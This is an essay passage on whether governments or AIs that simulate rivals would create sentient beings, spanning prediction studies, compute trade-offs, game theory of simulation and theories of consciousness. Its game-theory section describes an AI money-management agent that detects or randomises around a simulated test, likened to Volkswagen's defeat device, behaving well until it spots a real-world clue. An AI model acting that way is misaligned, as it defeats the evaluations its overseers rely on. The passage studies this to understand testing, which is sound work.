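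Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The organizers scored them by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. The winning entries did only somewhat better than a simple model the organizers had built with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. Different methods also tended to make large errors on the same families, which suggests that a better method would not have helped much with those data.

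To check whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the selected method did no better than predicting the average. The median gain in *R*² over a regression on a single variable was 0.01.

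Some outcomes were much easier to predict. Household income scored 0.53, and whether the child's biological parents were married scored 0.63. Even in the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median gain over predicting from one variable was only 0.06. These results come from half the sample. The team reserved the other half for a final check and did not try the newest methods.

In the Netherlands, 147 researchers took part in a challenge with far better data, which addresses the possible objection that a few thousand families are too few. They tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*). Some teams trained their models on government records for about four million people, and others on a detailed survey of about a thousand.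 The organizers scored predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1.

The best model reached 0.59 with the government records and 0.76 with the survey. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes the scores hard to compare, but the records-based model was no better than the survey-based one when the organizers tested both on the same people. A language model and another advanced model, both trained on people's life histories, scored 0.57. With the government records, adding people beyond about 100,000 improved predictions only marginally. The most useful information was whether people intended to have children, and when. A model given only those answers scored 0.64 on the survey sample. For someone modelling a rival cabinet, one reliable report of what its members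 intend might likewise be more useful than lifelong records on each of them.

This team also estimated how much of the error was due to chance. They simulated the biology of conception, miscarriage and failed contraception, and found that even a perfect model would score only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey and 0.88 to 0.96 on the records. The actual models scored well below that. Other kinds of chance may explain part of the gap, but better data or methods could close some of it.

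Salganik's 0.23 may not be an upper limit either. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models, using essays by British people born in 1958, predicted both outcomes about as well as genetic data or expert assessments, or better. The result comes from one generation in one country, but it suggests that what people write contains information that questionnaires miss.

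Crowds raise a different problem, because people copy each other. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, 2016) used 852 million posts by 51 million Twitter users to try to predict how often a post would be passed on. Their best model reached an *R*² of 0.42, or 0.48 on the posts for which they had complete information. The poster's past success alone predicted almost as well as everything else combined, while facts about the content alone scored below 0.05.

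They then built an artificial network of 7 million users, in which they knew everything except the random outcomes. Each post had a fixed tendency to spread, or catchiness, and each user who saw it passed it on at random. When all posts were equally catchy, perfect knowledge gave an *R*² of 0.93. When catchiness varied by just 15% around its average, the best possible *R*² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew exactly how catchy each post was. A few posts now spread very widely, and how far they spread depended heavily on luck. In one set of simulations, raising the error in estimating catchiness from 20% to 30% also cut *R*² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

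These studies show that, in several quite different settings, adding data can stop improving predictions early on. They do not prove that societies are chaotic, because poor predictions can also come from missing information, and only one of the models, Martin's network, simulated people interacting. The studies also did not test whether a model that reproduced people's thinking would do better.

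### More detail or more runs

A simulator with a fixed budget can use a better model or run a simpler one more often. Suppose a ministry wants to estimate the probability that a rival will invade, and the true figure is about 50%. Its budget allows either 100 runs of a detailed model or a million runs of a coarse one. Suppose also that each model has a bias, an error that would remain even after infinitely many runs, of 2 percentage points for the detailed model and 5 for the coarse one.

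On top of the bias there is sampling error, because a limited number of runs gives a somewhat random count, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 50 heads. For an event with a probability of about 50%, the typical sampling error is 50 points divided by the square root of the number of runs. The two errors combine as

total error = √(bias² + sampling error²)

| Model | Runs | Bias (points) | Sampling error (points) | Total error (points) |
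|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 100 | 2 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Coarse | 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| Detailed | 10,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

With the original budget, the coarse model is slightly more accurate. If computation becomes a hundred times cheaper, the ministry can afford 10,000 detailed runs, and the detailed model becomes much more accurate than the coarse one. It needs only about 120 runs to overtake the coarse model, so a 20% larger budget would have been enough. Extra runs barely improve the coarse model, because almost all of its remaining error is bias.

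So a shortage of computing power restrains a simulator only while the shortage lasts. A government that uses coarse models today because they make better use of its computing power might switch to detailed ones in ten years, even if its aims and morals stay the same.

The figures are invented, and the comparison assumes that the detailed model is less biased. If both models were off by 5 points, the detailed one would never be the better choice, however little computing it needed. The ministry also has to know the biases to choose between the models, and for rare events such as invasions it can only guess at them. Once the budget is large enough to make sampling error negligible, extra detail helps only if it reduces bias.

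### What a simulator can still learn from a chaotic system

Chaos mainly limits forecasts of a single path, such as which minister resigns in March and what happens next, but a government may be satisfied with a probability. Martin and colleagues mention an earlier Twitter study whose model explained only about a third of the variation in the size of individual cascades. Its predictions were still almost exactly right on average. When cascades were grouped by predicted size, the predicted and actual averages matched with an *R*² of 0.98. Someone placing thousands of small bets could do very well with that model. A president deciding whether to start one war can't average over many outcomes, but would still want to know whether the risk is 10% or 60%.

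Many strategic decisions also have short horizons. If errors grow 2.7-fold in a year, they grow by only about 4% in two weeks. Over a two-week crisis, halving the starting error therefore roughly halves the final error, so the logarithm in the horizon formula is no reason to use less detail. A simulator can also restart its model from fresh information every morning. Martin and colleagues note that forecasts of popularity become much more accurate once the forecaster has seen how a post, video or film does early on. They set such forecasts aside because early results come too late to help anyone plan a success from the start, but the forecasts would still be useful to a general staff that can change its plans halfway through a crisis.

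Comparing policies is often easier than forecasting their outcomes. Suppose a coarse model puts the risk of war at 35% if the fleet moves and 25% if it stays, when the true figures are 30% and 20%. Both forecasts are 5 points too high, but the model correctly estimates that moving the fleet adds 10 points of risk, which may be all the admiral needs. The errors cancel only if they are the same under both policies. Lucas argued that they often aren't, because people respond to the policy itself. A more detailed model of their decisions could help in those cases.

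All of these uses need ensembles. A probability estimate requires many runs, and so does a comparison, because two single runs may differ by chance. In the ministry's case, suppose each detailed run includes a cabinet of twenty people who can suffer. A hundred runs create 2,000 of them, and 10,000 runs create 200,000. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs and creates four times as many of these people.

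Small differences between policies take the most runs to measure. If two policies each carry a risk of about 50%, the ministry needs 5,000 independent runs of each to measure a difference of 2 percentage points with a typical sampling error of 1 point. Giving both policies the same starting points and chance events can reduce the number of runs needed, but in a chaotic system the paired runs diverge and this stops helping. In the rule for the simulator's books, *W* rises in proportion to the number of runs, while each new run improves the forecast less than the one before. A simulator that cares even slightly about the beings would therefore stop earlier than one that doesn't.

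For a simulator with no such concern, only the cost of computation limits the size of the ensemble. To estimate precisely how much luck mattered, Martin and colleagues ran 1,000 cascades for every combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of catchiness, or 8 billion simulations in total. The users were points in a network that either passed a post on or didn't, so the researchers had no reason to run fewer.

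## How a rival who can react changes the value of simulating it

A rival government, unlike a storm or a Twitter cascade, can react to being forecast. If it learns that another country's ministry runs a model of its cabinet, it can look for the model's mistakes, change its plans, plant false information or decide by tossing a coin. Some of these reactions make a more detailed simulation more valuable to the ministry, and others make it worthless.

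### Why conflict rewards the better model

In many conflicts, a small advantage is enough to win the whole prize. Suppose one navy's submarines repeatedly try to slip past another's patrols, and whichever navy wins more of these encounters wins the war. If neither can predict the other, each has an even chance of winning each encounter. If one navy's model of the other raises that chance to 51%, it has about a 73% chance of being ahead after 1,000 encounters and about a 98% chance after 10,000. By contrast, a farmer whose rain forecasts improved by one percentage point would earn only slightly more. The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent and that the losing navy never adapts, though it would have a strong incentive to.

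A rival can also look for situations that a crude model gets wrong. Suppose a model gives a commander the right answer in 95 of the 100 situations he might face. If the situations arise at random, he is wrong 5% of the time, but a rival who knows the other five can try to bring one of them about every time. The worst errors therefore matter more than the average error when there is a rival, and it can be worth adding detail to parts of the model that would otherwise seldom matter. But the rival has to know where the model fails, so keeping the model secret may protect the commander just as well and is probably cheaper.

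He could also choose a plan that works tolerably well whatever the rival does. The strongest poker programs do this by computing a strategy that no opponent can exploit by much. This doesn't require a model of any particular opponent's mind, or even a complete model of the game. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) lists simplified versions of games, in which players forget some of what they have seen, as a key component of the best game-solving algorithms. Poker has fixed rules, though, whereas nobody has a full list of the moves open to a state in a crisis.

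### Keeping the simulated rival convinced

The simulated rival may react too. If it works out that it is in a simulation, and it cares about what happens in the real world, it has a reason to mislead the simulator.

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives a simple example, in which a user is thinking of letting an AI agent manage their money. Investing the money is worth 1 to the agent and stealing it is worth 3. The user first runs the agent once in simulation, and if it steals there, the user never hands over the money and the agent gets 0. An agent that can't tell the simulation from reality has to steal with the same probability *p* in both. It passes the test with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected payoff is

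(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 3] = 1 + *p* − 2*p*²

The agent's expected payoff is highest, at 9/8, when *p* is 1/4. The chance that it passes the test and then steals is 3/4 × 1/4, or about 19%. An agent that could recognise the simulation would invest there, steal in reality every time and get 3. Convincing surroundings therefore cut the risk of theft from 100% to 19%, even though the simulation reproduces the agent equally well in both cases.

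Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched the cars to a low-emission mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions this case and an arms race in computer security, where viruses are built to detect decoy computers and antivirus companies respond with more sophisticated decoys. The paper also shows that running more tests may not help. If reality sometimes contains a clue that the simulator cannot yet reproduce, a cunning agent can behave well until it sees that clue. It would pass every test, and the simulator would learn nothing from running more of them until it could reproduce the clue.

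Keeping a simulated rival convinced that his world is real could require more sentient beings in the simulation, because his surroundings include other people. A simulated minister might never notice that the grain figures are approximate, but he would notice if his wife talked like a crude chatbot. The simulator might therefore have to model relatives, colleagues and journalists in detail, even if they have no influence on his decision. The simulator could limit this by modeling only a single hour in a closed meeting room, or by discarding any run in which the minister becomes suspicious, although that would mean more runs. Most people also don't look for evidence that they are in a simulation. The need to model other people in detail is greatest when the run is long and the rival expects to be simulated.

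Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, likewise find it plausible that simulating an agent without its noticing gets much harder the more the agent interacts with the world. If a program only has to name the size of a donation, it cannot tell a simulated request from a real one. If it has to log in to its owner's bank account to pay, the simulator needs a convincing replica of the online bank. The paper also considers the objection that a conscious being could tell from its own experience that it was not simulated. It replies that AI agents, at least, receive the world as a stream of bits, which a simulator can in principle reproduce.

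### Paying to simulate a possible partner

So far simulation has been free. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study what happens when one player can pay to find out what another will do, and the other player knows this. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If Bobble has told it to defect, it takes the whole $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI's code in isolation and see which it will do. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

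| Alice's choice | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate, then trust only if the AI will cooperate | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Bobble would defect if Alice trusted it, so she walks away and nobody gains anything. Adding the last row doesn't make Bobble completely honest, because if Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then gain by defecting.

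The new equilibrium balances these temptations. If Bobble defects with probability *d*, Alice expects 25 − 125*d* thousand dollars from trusting blindly and 18 − 25*d* from simulating. The two are equal when *d* is 7%. Bobble gets 25 for certain by cooperating, or 150 by defecting if Alice trusts blindly, so it is indifferent when she trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. The old equilibrium, in which Alice expects Bobble to defect and walks away, remains possible.

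If simulating cost Alice only $700, she would still do it five times out of six, because that figure depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble, however, would defect 0.7% of the time instead of 7%. If simulating cost more than $20,000, Alice would lose money on average, so she would stop simulating and walk away. Cheaper computing would therefore not lead someone in Alice's position to run more simulations of an AI that could suffer, but it would bring in people who previously couldn't afford any.

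Higher stakes have a similar effect. If every payoff apart from the cost of simulating were a thousand times larger, Alice would still simulate five times out of six, but the most she could sensibly pay for a simulation would rise from $20,000 to $20 million. She might then buy a very detailed simulation if nothing less could predict what Bobble's AI would do.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result. If the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulator can't trust the other player, then simulation that uses few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both, barring certain ties between payoffs. In a pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. A state might therefore help allies simulate its government and try to stop enemies from doing so.

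Simulation can also hurt the simulator. In another of the paper's games, the rival chooses between two moves, and the first is worth one unit more to it than the second, whatever the simulator does. Without simulation, the simulator can count on the first move, and its best reply gives it 2 and the rival 1. But if the rival expects the simulator to foresee its choice, it can plan to make the second move instead, because the simulator will adapt to whatever it has decided. The simulator's best reply then gives it 1 and the rival 2.

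In a third game, the ability to simulate a partner leaves both sides worse off. Two partners can start a business that earns them 100 each, and one of them would protect his share with a four-letter password. If the other partner can easily simulate him, she can learn his password and take his money. He foresees this and refuses to start the business.

### Rivals who leave the choice to chance

All these results assume that a simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do, including the outcome of any random choice. This is a very strong assumption, as a children's game called matching pennies shows. Two players each show heads or tails. The simulator wins one unit if the coins match and loses one if they differ. The rival chooses by tossing a physical coin where the simulator can't see it.

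Suppose the simulator has a perfect copy of the rival's mind, down to the last neuron. It runs the copy, which also tosses a coin and gets heads. This says nothing about how the rival's own coin will land. The chance that the copy's choice matches the rival's is

(1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

which is what the simulator could have achieved by guessing. A million runs would show very precisely that the rival picks heads half the time, and the simulator would still win half the rounds. In the rule for the simulator's books, *A* is zero however faithful the copy is.

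*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal odds. Knowing the odds doesn't help an opponent, but an opponent who could also predict the robot's random number generator would win every time. The random source therefore has to be private. If the robot's numbers come from an ordinary computer program and the simulator has copied the program's starting value, the simulated robot will make the same choices as the original.

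The paper then returns to trust. Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If it cooperates, they each make $20,000. If it defects, she loses everything and Bob gains $100,000. She can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn its odds of cooperating, but not what it will do this time. If Bob starts with a robot that always cooperates, he could switch to one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice would still lend to it. By the same reasoning, he can go down to about 83%, where she just breaks even on the loan. But then she can't recover the $2,000, so she doesn't simulate. Without the threat of simulation, Bob has no reason to cooperate, so Alice doesn't lend, just as she wouldn't if simulation were unavailable. More generally, simulation that reveals only the odds can't create an equilibrium that is better for both sides in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move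 before acting.

It can help if Alice has an option between full trust and no trust. Suppose she can also make a safer deal, in which each gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates and she loses only $25,000 if it defects. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she prefers the safer deal, which is worth less to Bob. So Bob usually sends a robot that cooperates 88% of the time, and occasionally one that always defects. Alice can now learn which robot she is facing by simulating it, and if that is cheap enough, both profit. Randomness can also protect cooperation. In a game like the one with the password, the partner can choose a password at random, so that a model of his mind would not reveal it and he no longer has to refuse the business.

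Few real rivals randomise perfectly. If a player shows heads 60% of the time, someone who notices this can win 60% of the rounds, but they can notice it from a tally of past rounds, without modelling the player's mind. A mind-like model is more useful than a tally only if the player's choices follow from thoughts that the record doesn't reveal. Randomisation also protects small, repeatable choices much better than large ones. A navy can draw its patrol routes at random, but few governments would decide at random whether to invade, and an invasion takes months of visible preparation anyway.

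### When both sides simulate each other

If both sides simulate each other, each faces an infinite regress. The ministry's model of the rival cabinet has to include the cabinet's model of the ministry, which includes the ministry's model of the cabinet, and so on.

One way out is to give every level of simulation a small chance of being the last. Kovarik and colleagues apply this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Before two AI agents act, they watch a joint simulation of themselves in the same position. The simulated agents first watch a simulation of their own, and so on, with perhaps a 1% chance at each level that the device stops there. On average there are 99 simulated levels below the real one. An agent can't tell which level it is on, so it is very probably in a simulation,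 and it gains from betrayal only in reality. The agents can therefore sustain cooperation if each follows the rule "cooperate unless the other agent betrayed me in a simulation I have seen".

The paper proves that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly with the same partner. Like a repeated game, the arrangement allows unfair outcomes, because one agent can use the same threat to extort the other. If the agents were sentient at every level, a single decision between two of them would create about 198 extra minds.

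With three players, the number of simulations can grow exponentially, because each simulated player may have to simulate two others. If each of those two simulations goes ahead with probability 99%, every simulation starts 1.98 new ones on average, and there are more than 900 at the tenth level alone. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call this "a hydra of simulations". Their own programs coordinate the random numbers that decide how deep the simulations go, so the process always ends. The expected running time can still be infinite unless the programs store their results. Most of the simulations are duplicates, so a program can look up an earlier result instead of running the same simulation again. If the simulations contained sentient beings, storing results would also greatly reduce the number of those beings.

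Strategists can also avoid the regress by working out an equilibrium directly, without simulating anybody. But according to *General Social Agents* (2025), the standard equilibrium concept has not been particularly good at predicting how people play a game for the first time. A model of how the rival's cabinet reasons, perhaps only two levels deep, might therefore predict its choices better than the equilibrium does.

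### Stronger rivals and hidden information

A simulation also has to finish before the decision is due. Suppose a rival AI does a thousand times as much computation per second as the ministry's best machine. Even with a perfect copy of the AI, the ministry would need almost 17 hours to reproduce one minute of its thinking, which is too slow if the ministry has to respond the same afternoon.

The ministry might still be able to predict the result without predicting each step, just as a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win without foreseeing the moves. It could also start the simulation months ahead, if the answer doesn't depend on recent news. The stronger side doesn't have this problem, because it could run a thousand simulations of an opponent that thinks at the ministry's speed before that opponent finished thinking once. Full simulation is therefore mainly an option for the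 stronger side. If simulated rivals suffer, most of them will probably be models of the weaker side.

A faithful model also needs accurate information about the rival, and the rival may be able to withhold it. In the 2024 paper on randomisation, Kovařík and colleagues note that a hostile player might share nothing about its robot and deliberately make the design hard to analyse. The 2023 paper mentions that the other side could do worse by supplying fake code or changing the code after sharing it.

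In 1944, the Allies invented an army in south-east England to convince Germany that the main invasion would come at Calais instead of Normandy. If Germany had simulated the Allied command using reports of that army, even a detailed simulation would have predicted Calais, and the detail might have made the German generals more confident in the wrong answer.

A rival can also avoid having the information in the first place. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) repeats the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that ignorance can be a strategic advantage, and suggests that AI agents might choose not to store new data for this reason. Similarly, a captain who hasn't yet opened his sealed orders doesn't know his destination, so even a perfect copy of his mind wouldn't reveal it.

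### When higher stakes are a reason for more detail

Higher stakes make a better prediction more valuable, but they don't add value to a simulation that can't improve the prediction. Suppose a general has to guard two mountain passes against an enemy who will choose between them by a private coin toss. If losing a pass would mean losing a province instead of a village, the general has more reason to randomise his own patrols, conceal them or fortify both passes. He has no more reason to simulate the enemy commander's life, because the simulation wouldn't help him predict the coin toss.

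A detailed simulation is much easier to justify when a government wants to know whether a neighbour will accept a border treaty. The neighbour's cabinet can't easily randomise its decision, which may depend on fears and factional quarrels that equations fitted to past treaties may miss. If the cabinet also wants the treaty, it has a reason to let the other side see that its intentions are honest, as Bobble did when it shared its code. A faithful model of that cabinet becomes more useful as the harm from a breakdown increases.

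But the rival's incentive to hide its plans and deceive also grows with the stakes. A cabinet that would ignore a spy in a fishing dispute might spend billions on deception before a war. In a pure conflict, the value of simulating the rival in detail can therefore rise more slowly than the stakes. It can even fall if the rival's extra secrecy degrades the model faster than the stakes rise.

A cabinet can make itself harder to predict by keeping secrets, making random choices and planting false reports, but ordinary people have few of these defences. The residents of a besieged city, for example, can't coordinate to mislead someone who is simulating how long they will hold out. They also leave far more data behind than a secretive cabinet does. A simulator might therefore get more reliable results from a detailed model of a million civilians than from a detailed model of the twenty people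 who command them. If that detail were enough for sentience, simulating the civilians would create vastly more beings who could suffer. But the simulator may not need that detail, because simple models often predict large populations well.

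## Whether accurate prediction needs a sentient model

A simulator trying to predict what a frightened minister will do gains from making the model feel fear only if that improves the forecast. If a program that feels nothing can forecast equally well, then *A*, the value of the added accuracy, is zero, and the simulator has no strategic reason to cross the sentience threshold. Whether such a program is possible depends on whether a good model needs only to give the answers the minister would give or must also copy the processes in his head that lead to them.

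### The weather model, the lookup table and the copied brain

A weather model calculates pressure, temperature and moisture step by step, and some of the patterns in the computer closely match those in a real storm. But "nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer", as Seth writes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He argues that a simulation is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if that thing consists of computation. The usual reply, made in the forum discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, is that a simulated calculator really does add. The weather example therefore doesn't settle whether a simulated minister feels fear, because we don't know whether fear consists of computation, as addition does.

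A lookup table gives the right answers without reproducing any of the processes behind them. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagines programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are sensible. At each turn, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. It could pass for an intelligent person for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block is mainly discussing intelligence, but it is at least as hard to believe that the machine feels sad when it prints a line about grief.

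Nobody could build Block's machine, which would converse by looking up replies in a stored list of every sensible conversation. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He says his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, but a strategist needs one that works. A table of a minister's responses to 20 successive moves, with two options for each move, would need about a million entries for the last step, which is easy to store, but with ten options per move it would need 10²⁰.

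Someone also has to fill in the table. If the ministry did this by running a detailed model of the minister a million times, any suffering would happen during those runs, and consulting the table afterwards would cause no more.

A brain emulation would copy the brain's structure and calculate how its cells affect one another. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that a computer would have experiences if it replicated the brain's computational processes in enough detail, for example down to individual synapses (the connections between brain cells). He doesn't need the stronger assumption that anything that behaves like a human is conscious, so he can accept that an emulation has feelings and deny that a lookup table that behaves like a human does.

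Block doubts that even a detailed simulation of someone's neurons or psychology would think. He imagines a robot controlled by a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing your psychology. When someone asks the robot for its favourite philosopher, it answers "Heraclitus", as you would, but the person inside understands neither the question nor the answer. Block admits that this sketch is not a full argument and that such intuitions are easy to manipulate. He mentions the philosopher William Lycan's objection that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a real brain, you would see only molecules bouncing about and might conclude that the brain had no experiences either.

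### Models that are neither tables nor brains

A useful strategic model would lie between the table and the emulation. It would have to compute answers to questions nobody had listed in advance, but it could leave out most of the brain.

In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky warns that a very accurate model of a person might itself be a person, and he supports this with a comparison to astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' positions using cycles that didn't much resemble the solar system. Later astronomers did far better by calculating, moment by moment, where simplified versions of the planets would be. Yudkowsky expects the best models of people to resemble their subjects in the same way. People talk about their own experiences, so a very accurate model has to predict that talk too. It may do so through an inner process that produces the words "I seem to have experiences" for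 much the same reason the person says them.

Yudkowsky thinks a model that works with probabilities instead of exact states might still be conscious, because its abstract parts belong to a working causal system.

But a strategist rarely needs a model accurate about everything. A ministry forecasting whether a cabinet will accept a treaty doesn't need to predict what the cabinet's members would say about the mystery of consciousness. A model can also produce such talk without having the modeled person's reasons for it. A language model, for instance, can write convincingly about fear after training on human descriptions of fear. Seth thinks human biases make people too quick to see consciousness in systems that use language. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for a model that has to predict a person in any situation, and much weaker for one that has to answer a few questions.

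A simulator might also want crudely simulated people to fill in the background. Bostrom considers simulations that fully simulate only a small group, or one person, and make everyone else a "shadow-person" with just enough detail that the fully simulated people don't notice anything suspicious. He says it is unclear how much less computation shadow-people would need, and not obvious that anything could behave indistinguishably from a real human without having conscious experience.

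The simulator could use a crude shadow-person even for someone the minister knows very well, such as his wife, if it repaired mistakes. Bostrom suggests that it could edit the mind of anyone who noticed an anomaly, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. A ministry could then erase the minister's doubts whenever his wife said something odd, although each edit might make him a less accurate model of the real minister.

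### What theories of consciousness imply

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. Fear, for example, is whatever state is caused by danger, narrows attention and produces an urge to escape. Computational functionalism adds that the right computations are enough for consciousness. On that view, a sufficiently detailed emulation of a minister would be conscious whatever computer it ran on.

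The best-known argument for this uses a thought experiment in which someone's brain cells are replaced one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Proponents conclude that the silicon brain is conscious too, because it seems strange that the person's experience could fade while they kept insisting they felt fine. Seth replies that such replacements may be impossible in practice. Nitric oxide, for instance, carries signals in the brain by spreading freely through cell membranes, so the silicon parts would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

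Functionalism leaves open how closely a model must match a brain to be sentient. Suppose a programmer represents a simulated general's fear as a number from 0 to 10, with higher numbers making the general more likely to retreat. Few functionalists would call this fear, because it has so few of fear's effects. The programmer then improves the forecasts by letting the number distort the general's memories, narrow his attention and change what he says to his wife, and by letting each of these affect the number in turn. Each improvement makes the number function more like fear, and at some point a functionalist would have to say that the simulated general is afraid.

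Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes, such as memory, speech and planning. A program might have such a workspace without simulating neurons. If a workspace is enough for consciousness, a fairly simple model of a minister could be conscious if it had one.

Since nobody knows which theory of consciousness is right, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues draw on several. In an approach they set out in 2023 and updated in 2025, they check an AI system for features that these theories associate with consciousness, such as a global workspace or a model of its own attention. Each of these indicators raises the probability that the system is conscious, but none is conclusive. Because the approach looks at how a system works, a chatbot that predicts the minister well could have fewer indicators than a less accurate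 model with a global workspace. As Seth points out, their 2023 review considers only theories compatible with computational functionalism, and its conclusions depend on that assumption.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory contradicts the assumption. It measures consciousness by how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. On this theory, a program matters only through its effects on the hardware, and ordinary processors score very low whatever they run. So even a perfect emulation of the minister on an ordinary computer would not have his experiences, though a machine with circuits physically connected like his neurons might.

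Biological naturalism, in Seth's version, holds that only living things can be conscious. He starts from the idea that perceptions are the brain's best guesses about what causes its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the state of the body and serve mainly to keep it alive. Seth connects them with emotions, which feel good or bad. Even single cells work to stay alive, and some neurons may fire partly to stop damaging chemicals from building up. It may therefore be impossible to separate what a living thing does from what it is made of, as we separate software from hardware. A computer that simulates a minister running out of food does nothing comparable to keep itself alive.

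Seth says his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, calls it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what conscious beings could be made of.

| View | Brain emulation on ordinary chips | Simpler model that remembers, plans and has moods |
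|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Conscious if detailed enough | Depends on how much of the brain's organisation matters |
| Global workspace theory | Probably conscious | Possibly conscious, if it has a workspace |
| Integrated information theory | Doesn't have the person's experiences | Doesn't have a person's experiences |
| Biological naturalism | Not conscious | Not conscious |

A being could also be conscious without being sentient as defined here, because its experiences might be neither good nor bad. But if a model of a frightened person is conscious because it reproduces what the person's fear does, its experience is probably unpleasant too.

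### When saving computation avoids sentience

If sentience requires something close to neuron-by-neuron detail, actors who want to save money will tend to avoid simulating sentient beings, even without meaning to. A ministry that replaced simulated neurons with a simpler model of beliefs and desires would pay for less computation and create nobody who can suffer. Even a ruler with no moral concern would make the switch if the forecasts were about as good.

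This changes if any model good enough to predict a sentient agent is also sentient. The ministry then can't end the suffering by removing detail unless it makes the model too crude to predict the agent. More efficient models could even increase the number of sentient beings. Suppose the ministry's 100 runs of a twenty-person cabinet, which created 2,000 sentient beings, used an emulation. Its engineers then find a model that is still sentient and predicts just as well with a thousandth of the computation. With the same computing budget, the ministry could run the new model 100,000 times and create 2 million sentient beings. It might stop long before that, because each extra run improves the forecast less.

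However, an actor might choose hardware that makes a simulation more likely to be sentient just to reduce its electricity bill. Seth notes that some computer chips modelled on the brain use less energy than ordinary ones, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. Under integrated information theory too, moving an unconscious simulation to physically brain-like circuits could make it conscious.

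### Suffering in parts of a program

A simulation could contain suffering even if none of its characters was sentient. Sotala and Gloor discuss "suffering subroutines", the writer Brian Tomasik's term for parts of a larger program that can suffer. They point out that evolution produced pain because it guides behaviour, and that pain might be the simplest way to guide it. A superintelligence that built worker robots or smaller programs to carry out its tasks might therefore give them something like pain, if that made them work most efficiently.

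In a strategic simulation, sentient subroutines could be in the software that runs the model. A ministry might describe a rival population with a few equations, then use thousands of small learning programs to search for the best plan against it. Each program receives a penalty when a plan fails. If those penalties hurt, the ministry would be causing suffering even though its model of the population contained no individuals. But a penalty can be just a number that changes some of a program's settings, and much more would be needed for the program to feel pain.

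Arbital's *Mindcrime* gives a more mundane example, in which the most efficient program for allocating a computer's memory is a complete agent with a model of itself. It suggests that the moral problem might be less severe if such programs were conscious but had nothing like pleasure or pain, though they would still die whenever the system replaced them.

Sotala and Gloor also give a reason why sentient subroutines might have more negative feelings than positive ones. They cite a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and relationships over time. A superintelligence that wanted its subroutines only for fixed jobs might find the negative emotions useful and leave out the positive ones. This is speculative, since an artificial agent could respond to danger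 without emotion, but it shows that useful subroutines wouldn't necessarily be happy.

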